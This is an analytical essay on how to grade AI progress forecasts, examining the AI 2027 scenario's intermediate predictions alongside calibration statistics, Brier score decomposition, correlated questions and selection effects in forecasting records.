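Readers can test a forecast before its final date if its author also predicted what should happen along the way, but few authors do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but calls the lack of intermediate predictions unfortunate. The post tries to supply them by working out what would have to happen before 2027 for the forecast to be likely.

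Kokotajlo and colleagues complain that claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague", and their story, AI 2027, gives figures for its intermediate steps, covering benchmark scores, revenue, computing power and the speed of research. In February 2026 they graded the figures for 2025.

### Measuring the pace

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes a method in which forecasters write down a detailed path and wait. They check whether events are roughly following the path and, if so, how fast, then shift the rest of the forecast to match. The grade measures the pace of events against the scenario's schedule, so 100% means they are on schedule and 50% means they are taking twice as long.

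In the story, for example, the leading AI company was worth $500 billion in June 2025, between two and three months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months, so the graders put the actual pace at 44% of the story's.

| Indicator | AI 2027 | Actual | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% | about 20% (2.5 of 13 points) |
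| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion | above 100% |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | 44% |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | two versions of the curve | | 66% or 104% |
| Speed-up of AI software research due to AI | | an estimate | 17% |

The SWE-bench figure in the last column comes from simple division. The miss may be due as much to the benchmark as to AI's abilities, since at least 16% of the benchmark's problems had tests that reject correct solutions. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a model that didn't cheat could have scored at most about 84%, just below the prediction.

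The overall grade depends on how the graders combine the paces. They first averaged within categories such as computing power and revenue, and then across categories, which gave 58–66% depending on the kind of average. Their headline figure is 65%. Averaging the fifteen predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but it lets computing power dominate, because seven of the predictions concern it and it grew mostly on schedule. Averaging by category lowered the graders' own grade, but they had a good reason to do it, since they are much less sure what a given amount of computing power will achieve than how much of it there will be.

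A pace turns into a date by division. AI 2027 has a "takeoff", the stretch from fully automated coding to superintelligence (AI far beyond people at nearly everything), that fills the year 2027. It starts 21 months after publication and ends after 33. At 65% of the pace, it would start after 32 months and end after 51, which is late 2027 to mid-2029, as the AI Futures Project calculates. The same division for the other averages gives:

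| Pace | Takeoff starts | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | end of 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The choice of average alone moves the end of the takeoff by about a year and a half. The group then also adjusted for its expectation that computing power and research staff would grow more slowly, and its model moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. That shift of six months to a year came from the model, not from any graded prediction.

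### Which curve, and which starting point

The time horizon has two paces because the curve the group originally shared contained an error and rose too steeply. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace that curve predicted. It grew at 1.04 times the pace of a corrected curve, taken from a typical run of the same model, one where AI surpasses human coders in March 2027. The published curve is the right one for grading the forecasters, because it is the one readers saw, but the corrected curve is the right one for judging whether the reasoning behind the forecast was sound.

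The 17% is harder to interpret. It concerns *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a kind of work, here the software side of AI research. Second Thoughts, a blog on AI, called uplift the most important part of the forecast. That seems right, since the predicted leap in 2027 comes from AI speeding up its own development.

Kokotajlo replied there that the grade was harsh. When the group wrote AI 2027, it overestimated the uplift at the time. METR then ran a randomised trial in which open-source programmers took longer on tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. The group lowered its estimate of uplift at the scenario's starting point, and its estimate for the end of 2025 was close to the scenario's original starting value.

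As a made-up example, suppose the scenario has uplift rising from 1.10 to 1.30 over the year, while the true figure rises from 1.00 to 1.14. Measured from the scenario's starting point, uplift has gained 0.04 of the predicted 0.20, a pace of 20%. Measured from the true starting point, it has gained 0.14, a pace of 70%. The 20% figure shows how far behind schedule events are, but the 70% figure measures how fast they are moving now, so dividing the remaining time by 20% would give a badly wrong date.

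Kokotajlo and Lifland themselves described the 17% figure differently. Kokotajlo warned readers not to conclude that progress was only 17% as fast as expected. Lifland wrote that the pace was "17% slower" than predicted, which would mean 83% of the predicted pace. That doesn't fit his remark in the same reply that the number was low. Nobody can observe uplift directly, and Lifland called the estimate an educated guess.

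Some of the qualitative predictions were also hard to grade. The AI Futures Project judged most of them on pace, including the prediction that AI agents would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. Many of these were vague, and a few weren't really predictions. One passage described a company writing rules for its model's behaviour, which companies already did when the scenario came out, and the graders admitted that it was an easy one. They recorded a clear miss on the race between companies. In the scenario, the leading company was three to nine months ahead, but the graders estimated that the real lead was at most two months.

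### Later gradings

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside check from autumn 2025, found that progress was about a month behind the scenario and that every prediction for August was "essentially realized" by the end of September. Five months of predicted progress had therefore taken six, a pace of about 83%. "Essentially realized" was generous, because the best SWE-bench score was still below the predicted 85% at the end of the year. The check acknowledges that the August predictions were the easiest to verify.

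The AI Futures Project graded the scenario again in August 2026. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated that progress was at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which indicators were included and how they were averaged. Some indicators had sped up, including valuations, which went from 44% of the scenario's pace in February to about on schedule by spring. That result depends on which prices are used. The scenario had the leading company worth $1 trillion in April 2026. Lifland relied on private trading in the companies' shares, but by official figures OpenAI was worth $852 billion.

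The group had also removed some predictions from the list. These were the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the SWE-bench miss, and the predictions about computing power for late 2025, which had mostly been right. Dropping old indicators makes sense for estimating how fast AI is moving now, but it makes the new grade a poor guide to how good the original forecast was. It also means the rise from 65% doesn't measure acceleration alone.

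The largest error in August was about public attention to AI. The survey the group had chosen to measure this showed no increase, and they wondered whether they should have picked a better one, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year before. They may be right about the public, but a forecaster's doubts about a measure are less convincing when she raises them only after it contradicts her forecast.

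Kokotajlo and his co-authors then used the pace, as originally intended, to estimate when automated coding would arrive. At 75%, it would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. Kokotajlo noted that three other methods gave similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident, and he set his own date one month earlier than the model's. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for all the methods, and they acknowledge that they may have leaned unconsciously towards results they already believed.

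Three months later, uplift had gone from one of the worst indicators to one of the best. Lifland and colleagues say that if METR's estimate from inside Anthropic is correct, AI is speeding up progress by an amount that the scenario reached five months later. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at the company, but their estimate is hard to check because Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, which finds that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

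In the company records that Naam uses, AI models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his adjustments, sixteen minutes at OpenAI. He calculates that AI 2027 overestimates these lengths more than a hundredfold. The gap doesn't quite show that the prediction failed, because AI 2027 used METR's scale, which counts the time a generally skilled programmer would need on a tidy, self-contained task. AI 2027 also said that real work might differ a good deal. A hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings, or a little over two years at one doubling every four months. It would matter more if it kept growing. Naam finds that it grew between June and October, but four months is a short period for judging a trend.

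### Does a good start support the ending?

A reader of Second Thoughts objected that AI 2027 is two stories. In the first, AI improves steadily until early 2027. In the second, it quickly goes from good test results to doing most white-collar work. The reader argued that the first can come true without the second, because jobs are full of awkward chores that AI shows no sign of learning to handle.

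How strongly the early steps support the later ones depends on how likely those early steps were under rival forecasts. Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance to a takeoff and 80% to slower change. If this year's results had a 60% chance under both views, she should stay at 20%. If they had a 60% chance under the takeoff view but only 30% under the slower one, she should move to 33%. A grade of 65% or 90% doesn't contain this information, because it compares events with only one scenario.

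The blog's author had written that the two views don't diverge in their predictions until AI is very advanced. Lifland replied that, taken literally, this would mean no evidence could separate them before then. He expects a good deal of such evidence, though he thinks it will need careful interpretation. The author softened the claim to "do not diverge much". High revenue does little to separate the views, because it fits both a takeoff and a very useful product that never automates research. Rapidly growing uplift is harder to explain on the slower view, so the dispute over METR's estimate matters more than any benchmark score.

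Even good evidence about uplift leaves the date loose. Zvi points out that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can make dramatic differences to when things happen. The simplest of the August models shows how. It takes uplift minus one, so that no help from AI counts as zero, and assumes that this quantity doubles at a steady rate until coding uplift reaches about 20, when AI no longer needs human programmers:

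Months to go = doubling time × log₂(19 ÷ (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo's middle estimates were an uplift of 2 and a doubling time of five months.

| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated coding |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | May 2029 |

The second row uses the doubling time that the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, after correcting for one unusually strong model. The third uses the top of the range from a METR study, which METR thought was too low. All three rows fit much of the evidence at the time, and their dates span a year and a half. In February the AI Futures Project had already guessed that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

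### Detail and probability

Measuring a pace also assumes that events are following the scenario's path. In the mid-2026 section of AI 2027, titled "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and tries hard to acquire chips. The August grading found no sign of this. Two figures in the same section were still about right. Chinese models were about seven months behind the leading American ones, compared with six in the scenario, and the estimate of 12% for China's share of computing power still seemed reasonable. But a pace of 75% can't describe a decision that the government hasn't made and may make late or never, and a long scenario contains many events of that kind.

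Each of them makes the full story less probable. For two events A and B:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, if A happens) ≤ P(A)

If fifteen predictions each had an independent 80% chance, all fifteen would come true only 3.5% of the time.

People often judge a more detailed story to be more likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) reports an experiment with 115 participants at a 1982 forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. The invasion supplied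 a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

The chain of causes in AI 2027 can have the same effect, making the ending feel more likely than if it were stated alone. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that being concrete means "depicting one of many possible futures", but they defend it as the alternative to vagueness. They wrote the story period by period so that each stage had to follow from the one before, then discarded the first version and started again. They also wrote a second ending and planned prizes for the best rival scenarios.

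The defence holds when the story is used for grading. If those fifteen predictions are well judged, about twelve should come true, and a count of six would be informative even though everyone knew that at least one would almost certainly fail. A more detailed story gives a grader more predictions to count. Rival scenarios with their own figures would also help, because graders could see which results distinguish one view from another. The defence doesn't make the story a good source of probabilities, which readers should take from the authors' separate forecasts.

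### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Part of the trust in AI 2027 comes from an earlier story, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Kokotajlo published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It describes AI year by year from 2022 to 2026. He had meant to continue until AGI but stopped there. AI 2027 lists "previous forecasting successes" among its foundations.

When Astral Codex Ten introduced the new scenario, it highly praised the old one, calling it a slightly garbled but basically reasonable history of the years that followed. It named three errors, two of them about dates. The old scenario had the United States restricting exports of advanced chips to China in mid-2024 and an AI playing the negotiation game *Diplomacy* at a strong human level in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. By the method Kokotajlo's group now uses, both came at more than twice the predicted pace.

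The third error was predicting a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen. Kokotajlo has since acknowledged that AI propaganda "hasn’t been as effective as feared". When Second Thoughts counted this against AI 2027, he pointed out that he had been talking about the 2021 story.

The 2021 story deserves credit for describing chatbots and their uses when few people had talked to one, but it is limited evidence for AI 2027. Readers singled it out after it turned out well, and nobody has graded the other stories people wrote about AI in 2021. It also ends before AI automates its own research, so its success supports Kokotajlo's judgement about steady progress, the part of AI 2027 that his critics mostly accept.

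### When the lead time is decades

People may not agree on which early steps matter for a forecast about 2100. One approach is to have opponents choose the steps together, which Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues tried for the Forecasting Research Institute in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Their 22 participants were split into a concerned group, which gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a comparable disaster, and a sceptical group, which gave 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

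Neither group moved much towards the other during the study. One of the best questions they found would, on average, narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by about one point. Such questions are limited because a result dramatic enough to sway a sceptic is usually one the sceptic thinks very unlikely by 2030, and if it doesn't happen, the concerned group can say it expected the danger later. The exercise still gives both sides a commitment that they can't quietly revise in 2030.

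Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggested *reciprocal scoring* for questions that nobody can settle in time. Each forecaster is scored on how closely she predicts the median forecast of another skilled group. If she can't communicate with that group, her best guide to its answer is usually the evidence its members will also be weighing. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Joshua Monrad and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers did become known, and found that it produced forecasts about as accurate as ordinary scoring did.

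Those questions had short lead times, though, and skilled forecasters have had practice and feedback on such questions. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 30% chance of AGI by a certain date but expects the other group to say 10%. Her best answer is 10%, so the organisers never learn what she knows that the others don't. This is a danger for AI questions, because experts and superforecasters have recently underestimated AI progress.

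Luke Muehlhauser, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examined past forecasting exercises to learn how well people can predict decades ahead. He found in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that most of them couldn't show whether long-range forecasting works. Many of the forecasts were too imprecise to judge, few had probabilities, and there was usually no baseline to show whether a correct forecast had been difficult.

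Tetlock's studies are the main exception, because he collected probabilities on defined questions and waited for the outcomes. In his first large study, political experts' accuracy fell towards chance at about five years. He and Christopher Karvetski, with colleagues, later checked forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead (*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, 2023). Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster with lead time for border changes, where expertise hadn't helped at short range.

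The researchers chose things that rarely change so that the forecasters would have a reasonable chance of being right. Someone who predicts that a country without nuclear weapons will still have none in 25 years is usually right. "No change" has been a poor forecast for AI even over a single year, so the forecasters' success on nuclear weapons gives little reason to expect the same accuracy from AI forecasts made decades ahead.

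## Calibration and how much a small record can show

AI questions with deadlines a few months away settle often enough for a forecaster to build up a record. To check her calibration, a grader groups the settled forecasts by the probability she stated and counts how many in each group came true. This invented record has 100 forecasts:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Came true | Share that came true |
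|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| 30% | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 70% | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 90% | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| All | 100 | 40 | 40% |

A calibration chart, or reliability diagram, plots the first column horizontally and the last column vertically. If she were perfectly calibrated, every point would lie on the diagonal. She is overconfident, so her points lie above the diagonal at the low end, where events happened more often than she predicted, and below it at the high end, where they happened less often.

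This forecaster used only five round numbers. If she had used more varied ones, such as 62% and 78%, the grader would have had to group nearby forecasts into bins, and the choice of bins can change the result. Suppose a bin from 60% to 80% holds ten forecasts of 62%, nine of which came true, and ten of 78%, five of which came true. The average forecast is 70%, and 14 of the 20 events happened, which is also 70%. The bin therefore looks perfectly calibrated on the chart, even though the forecasts at both 62% and 78% were far off. *Calibrate* (2022) warns of this problem with binning, a method that goes back at least to a ten-bin table of rain forecasts from 1920.

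Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, charted 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, in Niger, and got drastically different pictures with nine, ten and eleven equal bins. They propose letting an algorithm choose the bins, assuming that events given higher probabilities happen at least as often as those given lower ones. Many records of AI predictions have fewer than 92 settled forecasts, so a grader who bins them by hand should at least try several bin widths.

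### Calibration error, discrimination and uncertainty

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy divided the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

- Calibration error is the squared gap between a group's stated probability and the share that came true, averaged over all the forecasts.
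- Discrimination is the squared gap between a group's share and the overall share, averaged in the same way.
- Uncertainty is f(1 − f), where f is the overall share. The forecaster can't change it.

For the invented record:

Calibration error = 0.4 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0² + 0.1 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.0135

Discrimination = 0.4 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.3² = 0.0395

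Uncertainty = 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24

Brier score = 0.0135 − 0.0395 + 0.24 = 0.214

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives an easy way to see why the parts add up. The forecaster's original forecasts score 0.214. If the grader replaces each one with the share of predictions in its group that came true, so that her 10% becomes 20% and her 90% becomes 70%, the corrected forecasts score 0.2005. Saying 40% every time scores 0.24. Calibration error is how much the corrected forecasts improve on hers, and discrimination is how much they improve on always saying 40%.

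Someone who actually said 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated, with a single point on the diagonal, but his forecasts would not help a ministry decide which of the hundred developments to prepare for. The overconfident forecaster is more helpful. A reader who knows her record can treat her "90%" as 70%, but no correction will make his 40% separate likely events from unlikely ones. Her forecasts beat his because her discrimination exceeds her calibration error, which is the condition *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) gives for a useful forecast.

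Murphy's measure of discrimination doesn't depend on whether a forecaster gives higher probabilities to the events that happen or to the ones that don't. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that a forecaster who says 0% for everything that happens and 100% for everything that doesn't has the highest possible discrimination. He also has the largest possible calibration error, so he gets the worst possible Brier score, 1. Reversing his forecasts would give a perfect score of 0.

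The overall share is also a weak baseline when the quantity being forecast has a trend. Siegert tested forecasts of European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, when summers were getting warmer. When he replaced the long-run average with a baseline that used the previous summer's temperature, the measured discrimination fell by 45%. The same caution applies to AI benchmark scores, which have mostly risen too.

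### Ten forecasts and a hundred

Suppose a forecaster gives ten events an 80% chance each, and six of them happen. If she is perfectly calibrated and the questions are independent, the chance of six hits or fewer is 12%, so this result is unremarkable. Now suppose she gives a hundred events an 80% chance each, and sixty happen. The shortfall is the same in percentage terms, but under the same assumptions the chance of sixty hits or fewer is less than one in 200,000, so she is almost certainly not perfectly calibrated.

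The 12% isn't the probability that she is calibrated. Estimating that requires comparing calibration with a rival explanation, such as that the events she calls 80% likely happen 60% of the time. Exactly six hits out of ten would have a 25% chance under that explanation and a 9% chance under perfect calibration, so the result favours overconfidence by a factor of nearly three. Ten forecasts are still too few to show whether she is calibrated.

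*Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams* (Bröcker and Smith, 2006) adds bars to the chart to show how far a calibrated forecaster's points would stray by chance. For the ten forecasts at 70% in the invented record, a calibrated forecaster would get between five and nine hits 92% of the time, so six hits are little evidence of overconfidence. For the twenty forecasts at 90%, she would get 14 hits or fewer only about 1% of the time, so the overconfidence at the top of the scale is probably real.

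Metaculus (2023) reported that its crowd had a Brier score of 0.207 on the 64 settled yes-or-no questions in its AI record. A critic had called the crowd's accuracy "near chance". In reply, Metaculus simulated a perfectly calibrated crowd making the same forecasts, and that crowd scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The company rightly concluded that it had too little data to tell whether its crowd was well calibrated.

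Its other argument is weaker. Metaculus compared the crowd's score of 0.207 with 0.25, the score for saying 50% every time. If 30% of the questions had resolved "yes", for example, someone who expected that and said 30% every time would have scored 0.21, almost as good as the crowd.

Telling two decent forecasters apart takes even more questions. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, compares a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, all about 50%, with one who is always ten percentage points off. The second still has a 16% chance of the better score after 100 questions, and a 2% chance after 400. In 2010 MacKay won his mathematics department's World Cup forecasting contest by 0.002, beating a head of department who had submitted the bookmakers' odds. By his own rule of thumb a convincing win needs a margin of about 0.02, so he decided he had probably been lucky. *Wisdom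 of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (2020) found by simulation that even if the winner of the 2018 contest had known the true probabilities, he would have needed about 576 matches for a 95% chance of finishing first.

### Questions that share a cause

All these calculations assume that the questions are independent, meaning that the answer to one doesn't help predict the answer to another. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) notes that meteorologists made this assumption when they developed the statistics of calibration charts. Questions about AI are seldom independent. If a company finds a much better way to train models, scores rise on many benchmarks at once, and revenue and spending on data centres may rise too. A forecaster who expected slow progress will then be wrong on most of these questions for the same reason.

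A standard formula, which *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) applies to repeated answers from one AI model, converts n related results into an equivalent number of independent ones:

Effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two results, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The formula assumes that every pair has the same correlation, every result varies equally, and the grader wants an average, such as a share of hits or a mean score. It follows from the variance of an average, which is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times as large for related results as for independent ones.

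| Correlation | 38 questions count as | The most that any number can count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38 | no limit |
| 0.05 | 13 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 3.3 |

The Forecasting Research Institute has outcomes for 38 of the 172 questions in its 2022 tournament. Those 38 cover weapons and energy as well as AI, so a correlation of 0.3 between every pair is probably too high for them. It is more plausible for 38 questions about AI in a single year, although 0.3 is illustrative rather than measured. Open Philanthropy found that forecasters' optimism in a Metaculus tournament on AI progress differed significantly between questions about benchmarks and questions about computing power or publications. A shared cause would make errors within a topic lean the same way.

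Dependence can rescue even the forecaster with sixty hits in a hundred. Suppose she makes all her forecasts about one year. There is a 75% chance that it will be a fast year, in which 93% of the events happen, and a 25% chance that it will be a slow one, in which 41% happen. Her 80% is then exactly right for each question:

0.75 × 93% + 0.25 × 41% = 80%

The correlation between any two outcomes is about 0.3. In a slow year, the forecaster will get about 41 hits. She therefore has a 25% chance of getting sixty or fewer even if she is perfectly calibrated. If the outcomes were independent, that chance would be less than one in 200,000.

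More questions about the same year would hardly help her, but more years would. At a correlation of 0.3, a hundred questions about one year count as about three independent questions. Ten questions about each of ten years count as 27, if the pace in one year is unrelated to the pace in the next. The gain is smaller if fast years tend to follow fast years.

Forecasters can also share errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of different AI models. It estimates that consulting three such models is worth about as much as consulting 1.3 independent ones, and the formula above gives 1.2. Human forecasters who read the same papers and talk to one another may not be much more independent, so their agreement on a date deserves less weight than agreement among the same number of independent forecasters.

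### Picking the winner afterwards

A person who guesses at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten coin flips right. Among a thousand such people, about one will do it on average, and there is a 62% chance that at least one does. If reporters interview only that person, they will describe an extraordinary record, even though he can expect to get only five of the next ten flips right.

Many people make public predictions about AI, and readers usually hear about a past prediction because it came true. To judge the person who made it, readers need to know how many others made predictions. The success of the 2021 story *What 2026 Looks Like* is hard to judge for this reason.

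Even a contest with proper scoring can be won by someone who isn't among the most accurate forecasters. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated tournaments with 300 contestants and 100 questions, in which the contestants' typical errors ranged evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the best forecasters never won. The best forecasters all gave nearly the true probabilities, so their scores were nearly the same. The less accurate contestants' scores varied more, and there were so many of these contestants that a few scored higher because their errors happened to be in the direction of the actual outcomes.

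Aldous acknowledges that his contestants err independently, while real ones read the same evidence and tend to err in the same direction. The result also depends on how good the best contestants are. When he gave everyone larger errors, from 15 to 45 points, accurate forecasters won more often than inaccurate ones, though less reliably than most people would guess. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) simulated tournaments of only ten questions, in which lucky unskilled forecasters did better than honest skilled ones.

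Testing the winners again on new questions separates luck from skill. The Good Judgment Project did this with its superforecasters, who stayed accurate across hundreds of questions for two years in a row after their selection. Those later results are much better evidence of skill than the scores that got them selected.

### Picking the questions

In 1884 the American forecaster John Finley reported that more than 95% of his forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado" had been correct (Murphy, 1996, *The Finley Affair*). But tornadoes are rare. If they struck in 2% of cases, someone who always forecast "no tornado" would be right 98% of the time.

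Easy questions also improve Brier scores. Suppose a forecaster answers ten hard AI questions with 50%, and five come true. She also says 1% to ninety questions such as whether a certain company will announce AGI next Tuesday, and none of those come true. Her average score is 0.025, far better than the 0.093 that superforecasters averaged on the Good Judgment Project's questions, and her calibration is nearly perfect. Measured against someone who always says 5%, the actual frequency, her skill is 47%. But anyone could have given the same hundred answers, and measured against someone who did, her skill is zero. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments with different questions.

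Questions that are still open can distort a forecaster's record, even if no one intends it. Suppose that at the start of 2027 a forecaster is asked whether each of a hundred AI achievements will occur by the end of 2040. She correctly gives each a 50% chance, and each achievement that hasn't yet occurred has the same chance of occurring every year. By the end of 2030, about 18 will have occurred. Only those questions will have been settled, because none can be settled as "no" before the deadline. A grader who counts all settled questions will see that events she called 50% likely happened 100% of the time, and wrongly conclude that she underestimates AI. He should count only questions whose deadlines have passed.

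### Graders who know the outcome, and forecasts that change it

A grader who already knows what happened may read a loose sentence as a description of it. In a small record, a few such readings are enough to change the verdict. Suppose a forecaster made ten predictions at 80%, of which five clearly came true, two clearly failed and three are ambiguous. If the grader counts all three as failures, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would do that badly or worse only 3% of the time. If he counts all three as successes, the figure is 62%. It is safer to have someone who doesn't know the outcomes decide what each prediction would require, before anyone looks them up. This is difficult for AI predictions, because most people competent to interpret them will already know what happened.

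Forecasts can also change the outcomes they predict. Suppose a respected forecaster warns of twenty AI accidents and correctly gives each a 70% chance if nobody acts. Governments respond by halving the risk, so about seven accidents happen instead of fourteen. If the chance had stayed at 70%, seven or fewer would happen only about once in 800 tries, so she looks badly overconfident even though her warnings worked. She can avoid this by making each forecast conditional on nobody acting, but then the grader can score only the cases in which nobody acted.

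Influence can also improve a forecaster's record. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubled at a regular rate. Chipmakers turned it into a shared plan, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A forecast of rapid AI progress could likewise come true partly because it attracted investors. It would still be accurate, but it would be weaker evidence that the forecaster understood the technology.

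### What nobody can show about AGI

No forecast of when AGI will arrive has been settled, unless one accepts Huang's and Brockman's claims that it is already here. Some deadlines have passed, but they show very little. If AGI is defined strictly, so that it has not yet arrived, someone who in 2020 gave it a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2025 gets an excellent Brier score of 0.01. Separate forecasts for each earlier year would add more good scores but little evidence, and someone who thought AGI was impossible would score even better.

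The arrival of AGI won't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated either, because a calibration chart needs many events and AGI will arrive at most once. If it arrives by 2030, the evidence will favor a forecaster who gave that a 70% chance over one who gave it 30% by a factor of 2.3. That is about as much as a reader learns from one surprising benchmark result.

Nobody can yet support a claim to be calibrated about AGI, whether they forecast 2028 or "not this century". A forecaster can show that she is calibrated on short-term AI questions, but she needs separate evidence that her judgement carries over to AGI. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can be good at precise questions with near deadlines and poor at vague, distant ones. They also see no data for deciding whether to trust AI researchers' knowledge of the field or superforecasters' skill at forecasting.

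A reader can still check whether an AGI forecast is consistent. If someone gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 35% chance by 2035, using the same definition, at least one number is wrong regardless of when AGI arrives.

### How to read a claimed record

Suppose a newsletter writer announces in January that nine of her ten AI predictions for the past year came true. A reader could check the claim like this:

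1. Find the full list. Her old posts contain 24 predictions. Of the 14 she didn't mention, six came true, so the record is 15 out of 24.
2. Check that she published each prediction before the event. She posted two of the successes after the results were out, which leaves 13 out of 22.
3. Ask an outside judge to apply the criteria she wrote at the time. The judge rejects one of her successes, which leaves 12 out of 22.
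4. Compare the results with her probabilities. She said 75% each time, so she should have had 16 or 17 successes. If the questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would have a 3% chance of 12 or fewer.
5. Compare her with a baseline on the same questions. Her Brier score is 0.29, and saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

If she had not published probabilities, the reader would have to stop at the third step, knowing how many predictions succeeded but unable to tell how difficult they were.

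She claimed to get nine out of ten predictions right, but her record is worse than a coin flip's. She may still be a reasonable forecaster whose predictions fell in a year of slow AI progress, because with a correlation of 0.3 her 22 predictions provide only about as much evidence as three independent ones. Readers could save the list she publishes this January, with its probabilities, and grade it a year later.

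## The record of public promises and warnings with dates

Predictions about human-level AI are harder to audit than one writer's list for one year, because they are scattered across decades of papers, interviews and magazine articles. Two researchers collected 257 of them, all made since 1950, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. Armstrong and Sotala analysed the collection in 2012 and found that only 95 of the predictions gave a date for human-level AI.

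### Turning 95 statements into 95 years

People worded their predictions so differently that Stuart Armstrong had to convert each date into a single "median" year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year to which somebody gave a 50% chance, or the middle expert's answer if a source reported several. If somebody gave a date only for a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he left it unchanged. He also had to interpret phrases such as "within thirty years", which in 2000 could have meant either 2030 or a range from 2000 to 2030, with its midpoint in 2015.

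Such choices can shift the median prediction by several years. AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting, reread the statements for its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* and removed duplicates, survey summaries and other doubtful entries, which left 65 predictions. It then recorded the first year in which each person implied that AI was more likely than not. The median was 2037, while Armstrong's method gave 2030 for the same edited collection.

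Armstrong and Sotala tested the popular joke that AI is always about twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Fifteen predictions had failed by 2012, and their lead times looked much the same. Armstrong and Sotala conclude that newer predictions may well suffer from the same errors as the failed ones.

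The chart doesn't fully support that conclusion because it compares only lead times. A correct prediction made twenty years ahead would appear in the same place as a failed one. If AI had the same chance of arriving each year, an honest forecaster's predicted date would also stay the same number of years away. The paper repeats a less flattering explanation, that a date about twenty years off makes the speaker's work seem relevant but can't be proved wrong during his career. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) finds weak evidence that predictions cluster around twenty years ahead and little evidence that a bias causes this.

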